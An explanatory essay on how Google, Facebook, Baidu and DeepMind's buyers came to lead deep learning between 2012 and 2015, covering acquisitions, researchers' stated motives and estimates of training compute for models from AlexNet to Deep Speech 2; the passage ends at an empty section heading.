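# How companies took the lead in deep learning research and computing, 2012 to 2015

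## Deep learning in 2012: who did it and on what machines

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, but here the computer finds good values for the numbers by working through examples. The idea is decades old, but until about 2012 few researchers outside some university groups and speech laboratories took it seriously. By 2015 several of the largest internet companies had set up deep learning laboratories. Google had bought a University of Toronto start-up and the London firm DeepMind, Facebook had put Yann LeCun of New York University in charge of a new research group, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, had hired Andrew Ng of Stanford.

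Over the same years, the computation used to train the leading models grew very fast. How much of that growth company budgets explain depends partly on what researchers could already do without company money. The year 2012 is useful for checking this because Google and the University of Toronto each presented a famous network that year, trained on very different machines.

### What training involves

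A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the units below it, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. As Hinton, Deng and colleagues set it out in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), unit j computes

xⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ yᵢwᵢⱼ and then yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

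where yᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer below, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection between them, and bⱼ is the constant. The last layer turns its totals into probabilities, one for each possible answer. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters.

Training usually starts from small random weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of these steps, the network may give good answers on examples that were not in its training data.

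Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of it can happen at the same time. Units in the same layer can be computed independently, and the examples in a batch can be processed together because they use the same weights. That suits a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that computer games made cheap and that does many small calculations at once. Hinton and colleagues put the gain from GPUs at roughly 10 to 100 times. DiMarco (2023), in a history of the Toronto department's machines, gives 30 times over the multiprocessor computers of the day.

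A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or one addition. Each connection requires two FLOP whenever an example passes up through the network. Two fully connected layers of 2,048 units, a size that Microsoft used for speech, have about 4.2 million connections between them, so each example requires about 8.4 million FLOP. The backward calculation adds roughly twice that number. Training compute is the total number of operations for all layers, examples and repetitions. By convention, it covers only the final training run, not earlier failed attempts. Because it is a total rather than a speed, a researcher can reach the same figure with many chips in a day or a few chips in a month.

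### Companies were already involved

Neural networks were popular in speech recognition in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but they could not clearly beat statistical methods. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, attribute their later revival to better learning procedures, more computing power, more training data and better software engineering. Many of the people behind the revival were students of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, including Ilya Sutskever, who told Toronto Life, "We were outsiders".

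Companies noticed the speech work early. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl presented their results at a workshop in 2009, and Microsoft then invited both to its research laboratory as interns. Mohamed also worked at IBM. A third student, Navdeep Jaitly, took the method to Google. A university magazine has every reason to play up its own students, but here the technical literature bears it out. The 2012 review by Hinton and colleagues is a joint work of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, and the companies' groups ran all five of its large-scale tests:

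| Task | Company | Hours of training speech | Error, older method | Error, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Google voice input | Google | 5,870 | 16.0% (with far more data) | 12.3% |
| YouTube | Google | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

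The Switchboard result is the most informative of these because Switchboard is a public benchmark. The deep network did about as well on it as an older system trained on 2,000 hours of speech.

Deep learning quickly reached products. Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, told users of Google's new Android release that they were probably already talking to a neural network. Markoff (2012) reported in The New York Times that deep learning was also used in the speech service behind Apple's Siri and in Google's Street View. So the companies already had deep learning in their products when they bought laboratories in 2013, and had got it largely through internships and joint papers.

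### Google's thousand machines

Google also had a broader project, led by Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, and Andrew Ng, then a Stanford professor with a visiting post at the company. The team began work in 2011 and moved into Google proper in late 2012, according to *Brain*, a page by X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects.

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011) describes the experiment that made the project famous when Le, Ranzato and colleagues presented it in June 2012. They took one random frame, without labels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Their network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through intermediate layers. It had nine layers and a billion parameters, while other large networks in the literature had around 10 million parameters.

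No single computer could handle a network of that size, so Google's engineers wrote a software system, DistBelief, to divide it among many machines. One copy of the network occupied 169 machines. Five copies ran at once, each on a fifth of the images. They sent their corrections to a shared set of servers without waiting for one another, so one slow machine could not delay the rest. The run took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

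Afterwards the researchers looked for single units that responded to particular things. The best face unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, while answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. When the researchers removed images with faces from the training set and trained again, the best accuracy fell to 72.5%. Other units responded to human bodies and to cats, and the cat unit was popular with the press.

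The more practical test was on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. After further training with labels, the network chose the right one of 22,000 categories 15.8% of the time, against 9.3% for the best earlier method. In the paper's control experiment, the same network without the unlabelled training reached 13.6%, about two thirds of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from training a big network on labelled pictures, as the Toronto group was doing. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, credited the gain to the vast amounts of unlabelled data on the web, but the control experiment supports that only in part.

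The experiment still convinced one Google employee that raw computation had become the limiting factor in machine learning. The employee wrote in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* that computation mostly had not been the limit for the previous twenty years.

### Two graphics cards in Toronto

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each. The network had 60 million parameters in eight layers and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the researchers put half of the units on each card and had the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through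 the photographs.

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up 26.2%. A program made an error when the correct label was not among its five best guesses. Toronto's result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network of the kind that took less than a week to train had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

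This result was hard to dismiss. The contest was public and the organisers kept the test labels to themselves, so nobody could suspect the entrants of tuning their program to the answers. The improvement was also much larger than usual. On the 2010 version of the test, older methods had reduced the error rate from 28.2% to 25.7% since that year's contest, and AlexNet reduced it to 17.0%. The researchers published their GPU code, and anyone with $1,000 worth of graphics cards could try it. DiMarco, who watched the Toronto group closely, dates the general recognition of deep networks to this result, although the speech results were already three years old.

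Krizhevsky and colleagues also wrote that all their experiments suggested the results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". A company with the budget could buy more GPUs instead of waiting.

But in 2012 more hardware did not yet mean better results. Both groups tested their networks on an older edition of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories and 9 million images. Google's network chose the right category 19.2% of the time, compared with 32.6% for a slightly enlarged AlexNet. The two groups split the images differently, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Google's network had about seventeen times as many parameters as the standard AlexNet but did worse, most likely because of its design. AlexNet applied the same small filters at every position in the picture, whereas Google's network learned separate weights for each position. AlexNet also used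 a type of unit that made training several times faster.

### Google's experiment on three servers

A year later a Stanford group showed that even the YouTube experiment could be done without a data centre. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes the group's cluster of 16 servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. ("COTS" stands for commodity off-the-shelf.) A GPU could work out the corrections for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds. The group therefore bought Infiniband, a much faster type of connection common in scientific computing, and divided each image among the GPUs so that they had little to exchange.

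With three of these servers the group could train a network of more than a billion parameters in a couple of days. Their version of Google's network, with 1.8 billion parameters, had a unit that recognised faces with 88.2% accuracy on a very similar test, somewhat better than the original. All 16 servers together could train a network of 11.2 billion parameters in about three days, using less than 2% as many machines as Google. This larger network was slightly less accurate, at 86.5% for faces and 69.4% for cats, compared with 88.2% and 73.0% for the smaller one. Coates and colleagues admitted that they did not yet know how to make use of such scale.

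The cost is less certain than the number of machines. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put Google's equipment at about $1 million and the Stanford system at about $20,000. Coates and colleagues give no price. The lower figure cannot be right for the full cluster, since 64 cards at roughly $500 each would come to $32,000 without the servers. It is plausible for the three-server version, which is also the fair comparison with Google's network. The saving was real, but the fifty-to-one ratio rests on press figures. Google also already owned its machines for other purposes, so it only had to set them aside for three days to run the experiment.

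Stanford had help that an ordinary university probably would not have had. One of the six authors worked at Nvidia, which made the chips. Another was Ng, who had helped to run the Google experiment, and that experiment's lead author, Quoc Le, gave advice on reproducing it. Still, the machines were at Stanford and the parts were commercially available. Public institutions could also build larger networks. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) describes a similar network with over 15 billion parameters on a computer at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory.

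### What universities lacked

A university could manage one large training run, but not easily dozens. Le and colleagues compared their network with several rival methods, and each of those also used 1,000 machines for three days. Deng and colleagues recall that training networks for speech recognition was so slow, even on GPUs, that nobody could run the experiments needed to find out which parts of their method made it work. Researchers chose the number of layers and the size of each correction largely by trial and error, and every trial required a full run. Figures for training compute leave out these trials, so they understate what a company gained from owning a thousand machines.

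Good engineers were scarce as well. The first version of the Stanford group's GPU code reached 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion, and the researchers had to change the structure of the network to get most of the remaining speed. According to DiMarco, one staff member at Toronto designed and built the machine learning group's GPU computers and improvised the cooling. Google had a team to write DistBelief, which let its researchers describe a network without working out how a thousand machines would communicate. In late 2012 Hinton and colleagues called the difficulty of using large clusters the biggest disadvantage of deep networks in speech.

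The gap in data between companies and universities depended on the subject. Anyone could use ImageNet's photographs, and a university won the ImageNet contest. For speech, the standard Switchboard training set held 309 hours, while Google trained on 5,870 hours from its own voice service. Recordings helped much more when they came with transcripts. When Microsoft doubled its 24 hours of transcribed voice searches, sentence accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.7%, while the same amount of extra speech without transcripts added 0.2 points. Google used its existing speech recogniser to match its recordings to the right sounds. No university had a product like that or customers who used it.

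## The purchases and new laboratories in announcements and participants' accounts

This evidence doesn't prove that researchers moved to companies for the computers. They might also have gone for the salary, for good engineers to work with, or because a company's head recruited them personally. The buyers' and sellers' stated reasons help to separate these motives but call for some care. Companies and universities used their announcements as advertising and mostly left out prices, which reporters got from people close to the deals. The fullest accounts came years later, when everyone involved knew the outcome. Metz drew on hundreds of interviews for *Genius Makers* (2021), and Sebastian Mallaby wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis.

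### DNNresearch

Yu Kai, a researcher who had recently started at the Chinese company Baidu, knew Hinton from a conference and took notice of AlexNet. Baidu made the first offer, $12 million for Hinton and his two students, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, to join the company in Beijing, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people. Hinton turned it down, but the sum surprised him. "We did not know how much we were worth," he told the newspaper. He consulted lawyers and decided to hold an auction to find out.

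In December 2012 Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for DNNresearch, a company the three men had incorporated that year. DeepMind, itself a start-up, soon dropped out. The others raised their bids to $20 million and then $25 million. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Google and Baidu continued to $44 million, when Hinton and his students stopped the auction and chose Google, although the bids were still rising.

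This was an acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff, and Google paid nearly $15 million per person. Agence France-Presse reported in *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) that Google had not disclosed the price. The figure of $44 million became widely known through Metz's book eight years later. Hackford (2021) repeated it in *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* for the Computer History Museum, but her article was an account of an event with Metz, so it is not an independent source. Documents from the auction, which Metz and colleagues had for at least some of the bids, are better support. For Baidu's original $12 million offer, they relied on three people familiar with it.

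The terms are easier to establish, because Hinton's employer, the University of Toronto, published them. According to its *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, dated 12 March 2013, Hinton would divide his time between the university and Google, working at Google's Toronto office and spending several months a year in California. Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google. The deal would support Hinton's remaining graduate students and leave them free to choose their own research. Google had also recently given his research group $600,000 to support university work. This gift was separate from the purchase price, which was more than seventy times as large.

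Hinton held an auction because money mattered to him, but it was not his only concern, since he stopped the auction early instead of letting Baidu and Google keep bidding. Location probably mattered a good deal too. Baidu's first offer meant moving to Beijing, and Hackford recounts that Hinton's back injury was so severe that he could not sit down. Google let him keep his research in Toronto.

He also said in March 2013 that he was going to Google to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation". Of all the reasons that the leading researchers gave for these moves, this is the clearest evidence that computing power was part of the attraction. He gave it at the time, though he was praising a new employer in public. The reason is slightly surprising because his group had just won with two gaming cards, although the group expected faster ones to help.

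### Facebook AI Research

Facebook first bid for DeepMind, an existing laboratory. When the bid failed, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a new one. He had already begun to recruit from Google. Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* (2015) describes how he hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, one of the researchers behind Google's YouTube experiment, and then tried to recruit Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of network that AlexNet used.

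LeCun did not want the job at first. He told Ball, who interviewed him for New York University, that Facebook had called him and Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher in Montreal, for advice. When the company asked if he would join, he answered that he was happy as an academic, that he could not pursue robotics or computational neuroscience in industry, and that he would not move from New York. He suggested other people instead. Later he told Zuckerberg by phone, "I'm not leaving NYU and I'm not leaving New York." After the two met in California, Facebook accepted both conditions. LeCun would remain a part-time professor, keep his students and run the company's laboratory from an office just up the street.

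Facebook announced the laboratory in December 2013, during the field's main annual conference. Zuckerberg attended, gave a reception for leading researchers the night before the announcement, and spent much of his remaining time there recruiting. A commentary in The Conversation that week called the laboratory his response to Google's purchase of DNNresearch. That is plausible, but Facebook may have moved first. Metz and colleagues report that it was pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012, before Google announced that purchase. However, Mallaby dates the approach to DeepMind differently, and Metz and colleagues relied on what three people remembered a decade later.

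Facebook publicly explained its new AI group in terms of data. Zuckerberg had told investors that October that the group would do research "using all of the knowledge that people have shared on Facebook", as Agence France-Presse reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013). He hoped the group would help the company answer people's questions and build services that were more natural to use. Facebook gave no budget in the announcement, but named three sites: New York, London and its headquarters in Menlo Park, California. By 2015, however, the third office was in Paris, where about five people worked with INRIA, the French national computing institute.

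LeCun talked mostly about freedom. He told Popular Science that Zuckerberg had given him "carte blanche". He had asked for long-term goals, some choice for researchers over their own work, and openness about results, and he presented these as ways to attract the best people. The policy of openness was therefore at least partly a recruiting tool, because academics build their careers on publications and a company that kept their work secret would have struggled to hire them.

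Facebook seems to have kept its side of the bargain. LeCun said in 2015 that his group published nearly everything and released much of its code, and its members helped develop Torch, a free software library for machine learning, with people at Twitter and DeepMind. But publishing papers did not give other researchers access to Facebook's photographs or data centres. Metz argued at the museum event that only a few very large companies, and some countries, had the data, processing power and capital to build AI applications.

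The laboratory was still small in 2015. Popular Science counted about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers, while MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) reported 50 researchers and a plan to grow to 100. LeCun said Facebook differed from a university in that an idea that worked could reach 1.5 billion people within a month. He hardly mentioned computers in these interviews. He may have had them in mind when he told Ball that some projects were better done in industry, but that is weak evidence that he moved for them.

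### DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine able to do anything a human brain can. The financier Peter Thiel, their first major investor, and his firm put in £1.4 million, and Elon Musk invested later. The company's best-known work was a program that learned to play old Atari video games. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, saw a demonstration and wanted to buy the company.

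Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought that was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, he concluded that he had to sell after DNNresearch, a company of three people, was auctioned for far more than DeepMind could pay. On their account, researchers were scarce and DeepMind needed a rich owner to keep them.

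Later accounts give more weight to resources in general. Page argued that Hassabis could spend his career building a company as big as Google or use the one Page had already built, and Hassabis wanted more computing power than any start-up could buy. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Mallaby's biography, goes further and says that Hassabis understood when he sold that the ability to pay would decide the AI race. This may be right, but it could also reflect hindsight, since Google's cash had proved so useful by 2026. According to the same biography, Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to make DeepMind independent again. They persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards this, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years without success. For some of that time, Hassabis evidently thought he could find the money elsewhere.

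The founders required that DeepMind stay in London, that nobody use its technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Google agreed to these conditions. Facebook offered the founders more money for themselves, but Zuckerberg would not accept the conditions, according to Metz and colleagues. A review of Mallaby's biography on the discussion site LessWrong says instead that Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both accounts may be true, but they also show Hassabis in a good light, and he is probably the source of at least one. Still, he and his partners turned down the larger payout, so personal gain cannot explain why they chose Google over Facebook.

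Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 but would not give the price, and reported figures differ. The technology site Re/code, which broke the story, reported $400 million, according to *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014). The Information, another technology site, reported more than $500 million. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (Agence France-Presse, 2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. Metz and colleagues put Google's offer at $650 million.

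An edit to The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind* (2014) may explain part of the spread in reported prices. The article first gave a reported $400 million, which it converted to £242 million. Thirty-five minutes later the newspaper changed this to £400 million, or $650 million, based on its own information. At the first version's exchange rate, £400 million is about $660 million, so the two revised figures are the same price after rounding. Someone early on may have heard "400 million" and assumed dollars, though nobody has shown this. The higher figure is more likely, since The Guardian and The New York Times both reported it from their own sources. At that price, DeepMind would have cost about fifteen times as much as DNNresearch.

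Re/code's sources described Google's acquisition of DeepMind as largely a purchase of talent and said Page led it personally. Consistent with this, Google reportedly based its offer on a price per engineer. DeepMind's website was a single page, and the company had nothing on sale that could justify such a sum.

The board did not meet until 14 August 2015, about nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk and Page both attended. They had quarrelled at Musk's birthday party the month before, when Musk said that intelligent machines could destroy humanity and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The founders had wanted independent people to keep watch on Google. But Google had bought the whole company, and Musk, who had invested partly to stay close to the technology, no longer had any control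 over it.

Musk responded by helping to found a rival to Google. A few weeks after the party he had dinner with Sam Altman, who ran a programme for start-ups, and several researchers, and in December 2015 they announced OpenAI, at first a non-profit laboratory. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Metz and colleagues attribute Musk's decision to his alarm at Page's optimism and his anger at losing DeepMind, which he had tried to buy himself. Hassabis was angry too, because he had only recently discussed DeepMind's safety with Musk at the board meeting. Sutskever, one of the three people from the DNNresearch auction, left Google to lead OpenAI's research.

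### Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley

After losing the auction for Hinton, Baidu set up an Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, with a small office in Cupertino, California. On 16 May 2014 Baidu (2014) announced that Andrew Ng would be its chief scientist and lead Baidu Research, which had laboratories in Beijing and Silicon Valley. Ng went on leave from Stanford and gave up his daily duties at Coursera, the online education company he had co-founded, but stayed on as chairman.

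Time's *Chinese Search Giant Baidu Moves Into Google's Backyard* (2014) described a $300 million investment by Baidu in a research and development centre with 200 staff, and *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) gave the same figures. MIT Technology Review reported after a visit that year that the money was to last five years and pay for a development office as well as Ng's laboratory. The target for AI researchers was 70, about a third of the promised staff.

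The $300 million works out at $60 million a year for everything. With 200 people in place, that would be $300,000 a person, which would not leave a great deal for computers after Silicon Valley pay and rent. Baidu may also have paid for machines from another budget, so Ng could have had more computing than this sum would buy. The $300 million is therefore poor evidence of how much a company was spending on deep learning hardware in 2014. The 15,000-square-foot office was still mostly empty when MIT Technology Review's reporter visited.

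It is plausible that Ng went to Baidu for GPUs, but the evidence is circumstantial. He had worked on Google's YouTube experiment and then on Stanford's much cheaper repeat of it with GPUs. He chose Adam Coates, the lead author on the Stanford paper, to head the new laboratory, and they both described their plans in Forbes' *Inside Google Brain Founder Andrew Ng's Plans To Transform Baidu* (2014). Baidu was already keen on GPUs. Ren Wu, a scientist at its institute, told Nvidia, which sold them, in 2014 that much greater computing resources were a key factor in deep learning's progress, but he did not discuss why Ng had come. This evidence makes it clear that Ng meant to use GPUs, but it does not establish that he could not have had them at Google, or that he would have stayed at Stanford if Stanford had bought more.

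By March 2017 Baidu had filled its Sunnyvale centre with nearly 200 employees and was about to open a second site nearby for another 150, according to Ma (2017) in *Baidu Set to Open Second AI Lab in Silicon Valley*.

### Later careers

Ng resigned from Baidu that same month, Fortune (2017) reported. He now runs Landing AI and DeepLearning.AI and teaches at Stanford as an adjunct professor, according to Stanford HAI's *Andrew Ng*. Hinton worked half-time for Google until 2023, and the University of Toronto now lists him as an emeritus professor. Facebook's parent company, Meta, put LeCun's laboratory under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in 2025, and LeCun left around the end of that year to start a company. Google merged DeepMind with the Brain team in 2023. Hassabis, who had spent three years trying to take DeepMind out of Google, still ran the combined laboratory in 2026 and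 told Axios that he felt no immediate pressure to make hasty decisions about money.

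## What estimates of training compute show

Estimating how much arithmetic each model took is a more direct way to check how much company money contributed to the models than looking at stated motives, which cannot settle the question. Many papers describe the network, the data and the hardware in enough detail to make these estimates.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the best-known estimates in *AI and Compute* (2018), using two methods. The first counts operations:

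training compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data

The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the 3 covers the forward and backward calculations together. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion multiply-adds for one photograph, and its training made 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs:

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 = 4.86 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

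A petaFLOP (PF) is 10¹⁵ operations, so this comes to 486 PF. OpenAI published a figure of 470 PF, presumably after rounding one of the factors. Its charts use a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 86,400 PF.

The second method needs no knowledge of the network's design. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time in seconds and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the program really achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs. AlexNet ran for about five and a half days on two cards with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations a second each:

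2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 = 4.96 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 500 PF

The two results agree very well, partly by luck. The second method would have given 300 PF with a utilisation of 20% and 750 PF with 50%. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Both methods estimate the training compute for one network, not the seven behind Toronto's winning entry.

### Oxford keeps up with Google

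OpenAI's estimates for AlexNet and four later models are:

| Model | Built at | Task | Year | Hardware and time | By operations | By chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Toronto | Photographs | 2012 | 2 GTX 580, 5–6 days | 470 PF | 500 PF |
| VGG | Oxford | Photographs | 2014 | 4 Titan Black, 2–3 weeks | 8,500 PF | 10,000 PF |
| Seq2Seq | Google | Translation | 2014 | 8 K20, 10 days | 7,300 PF | 8,100 PF |
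| ResNet | Microsoft | Photographs | 2015 | no estimate | 10,000 PF | no estimate |
| Deep Speech 2 | Baidu | Speech | 2015 | 16 Titan X, 5 days | 26,000 PF | 21,000 PF |

The factors OpenAI printed for Seq2Seq multiply to about 11,100 PF, not 7,300. For VGG it printed a training time of 15 days, which gives 8,700 PF; reaching 10,000 would take 17 days. Errors of this size don't matter much when the estimates are this rough, and by any of these figures Oxford and Google used similar amounts of training compute in 2014.

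In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested whether a network like AlexNet would improve with more layers, and went up to 19. Their entry, VGG, came second in that year's ImageNet classification contest with an error rate of 7.3%, behind Google's GoogLeNet with 6.7%, and won the contest for locating objects in the picture. They later reduced their classification error to 6.8% by averaging only two networks. Their best single network had an error rate of 7.0%, compared with 7.9% for a single GoogLeNet. Google's design shrank the image early on to save computation, so Google probably did not win by using more computation.

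Oxford had some help from industry, since Nvidia donated the GPUs. But these were four gaming cards in one off-the-shelf machine, and the software was a modified version of a free library.

The Oxford group had reached company scale before Google hired Simonyan and Zisserman. The two had founded a company, Vision Factory, with their colleague Max Jaderberg, and all three joined Google DeepMind, according to the University of Oxford. *Google teams up with Oxford University to advance artificial intelligence research* (The Next Web, 23 October 2014) reported that Google had hired seven people from Oxford, three of whom would remain professors there. This was within two months of the first version of the VGG paper. A later version lists Simonyan's affiliation as Google DeepMind and Zisserman's as both institutions. Google also promised the university a seven-figure sum, to be split between two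 departments.

### From two chips to sixteen

The chip-time method also helps explain the growth in training compute from AlexNet to Deep Speech 2. AlexNet was trained on two chips, and Baidu used 16 for Deep Speech 2. Peak speed per chip rose from 1.58 trillion to about 6 trillion operations a second, and the share of that speed the program reached rose from an assumed 33% to 50%. Training time fell from five and a half days to five.

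8 × 3.8 × 1.5 × 0.91 ≈ 42

On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for 56% of the 42-fold growth, faster chips for 36% and better utilisation for 11%, while the shorter run subtracts 3%. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the later growth among the ten largest models to the quantity of hardware. Anyone could buy the faster chips, but a company's budget might explain the eightfold increase in their number.

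The cost was small, however. A Titan X cost about $1,000 at its 2015 release, so sixteen cost about $16,000, compared with $1,000 for AlexNet's two cards. If the cards lasted three years, using all sixteen for five days cost about $75. Servers, networking and electricity would bring the cost of the final run to a few hundred dollars at most. Spending on GPUs had risen sixteenfold, but a well-funded university group could still match it. Stanford's 2013 cluster already had 64 GPUs.

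Even the 42-fold figure may be too high for a typical run at Baidu. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) states that training one model would take three to six weeks on a single GPU. At the reported speed of 3 trillion operations a second, that is about 5,000 to 11,000 PF, roughly the same as VGG. But the same sentence mentions "tens of exaFLOPs", or tens of thousands of PF. The team most often used eight GPUs, so OpenAI's estimate probably describes one of the larger runs. Dario Amodei worked on both the speech system and the estimates, so he presumably knew which run the estimate described.

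Baidu's advantage is easier to see in the work surrounding the final training run. The paper has 34 authors, and many of its pages are about making training faster. Each GPU held a copy of the network and processed its own share of a batch of recordings. Before the next step, every GPU needed the sum of the corrections that all of them had calculated. Standard software took 21,563 seconds for this exchange during one pass through the English data on 16 GPUs. Baidu's engineers wrote their own version, which took 1,394 seconds, and this alone made training 2.5 times as fast. They also moved the calculation of the error onto the GPUs and wrote their own system for allocating memory. The new system was seven times as fast as its predecessor, and experiments that had taken weeks now took days.

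The team used that speed to run several experiments. In one, they trained networks of four depths, each with and without a method that rescales the values passing between layers. All eight networks had 38 million parameters, but the error rate on test recordings fell from 13.6% for the shallowest standard network to 9.5% for the deepest one with rescaling. If each run took three to five days, a single server would need about a month to train all eight. At the old speed, it would have needed at least six months.

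Baidu also had more data. Its own collections supplied 8,600 of the 11,940 hours of English speech and all 9,400 hours of Mandarin. Other researchers could also obtain the rest of the English recordings.

### How fast training compute grew

A comparison of five models depends heavily on which five are chosen. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used a larger set of 123 notable systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Where a paper did not state the training compute, they estimated it with OpenAI's methods. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against each system's date and calculated the doubling time from the slope. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2016, it doubled every 5.3 months.

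That second figure is based on only 20 models. Its 95% interval runs from 3.9 to 8.5 months, or growth of between 2.7 and 8.4 times a year. Training compute rose 42-fold in the 39 months from AlexNet to Deep Speech 2, which implies a doubling time of 7.2 months, well inside the interval.

Sevilla and colleagues found that growth in training compute became faster around 2010, but they saw no sudden jump when deep learning took off. Starting the new era in 2012 instead changed their estimate of the doubling time up to 2022 only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. They prefer 2010 because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs by then. The faster growth had been under way for about three years when Google bought DNNresearch in 2013.

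Sevilla and colleagues did see a jump in late 2015, with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. From then on, a separate group of very large models appears in their data, all from big companies "whose larger training budgets presumably enabled them to break the previous trend". The size of the jump is uncertain, since they put it at 10 to 100 times in one place and 100 to 1,000 times in another. They first picked out the very large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident that these models form a separate category. Their explanation about budgets is also an inference, because they had no inside knowledge of what the companies spent. Still, they cite a rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version. Even a tenth of that would be far beyond anything in the table above.

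AlphaGo also explains most of a well-known disagreement about how fast training compute grew. OpenAI reported that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, much faster than Sevilla and colleagues found. OpenAI based this on 15 models, chosen partly because they used a lot of compute for their time, with AlexNet near the beginning and AlphaGo Zero near the end. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. But by the end of 2015, Deep Speech 2 had reached only 42 times as much, so the remaining factor of about 7,000 came in less than two years. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to roughly OpenAI's period, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months for all models and 4.5 months without the very large ones. The 3.4-month figure therefore describes 2012 to 2017 as a whole fairly well, but it doesn't describe the years when companies were buying laboratories well.

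Epoch AI has since updated the estimates several times. In 2024, with three times as much data, it estimated that training compute had grown 4.1 times a year for notable models since 2010, and 5.3 times a year for models among the ten largest when they came out. Its preferred analysis of the largest models excludes the 2017 versions of AlphaGo, because most of their compute was used to play games that generated data. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, gives 4.4 times a year. Its *Trends in AI* (November 2026) gives a headline rate of five times a year, but only for leading language models since 2020. Epoch AI gives no new rate for 2012 to 2015 alone in these updates. The longer-run rates all fall within the wide interval for 2010 to 2016.

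### The machines companies built

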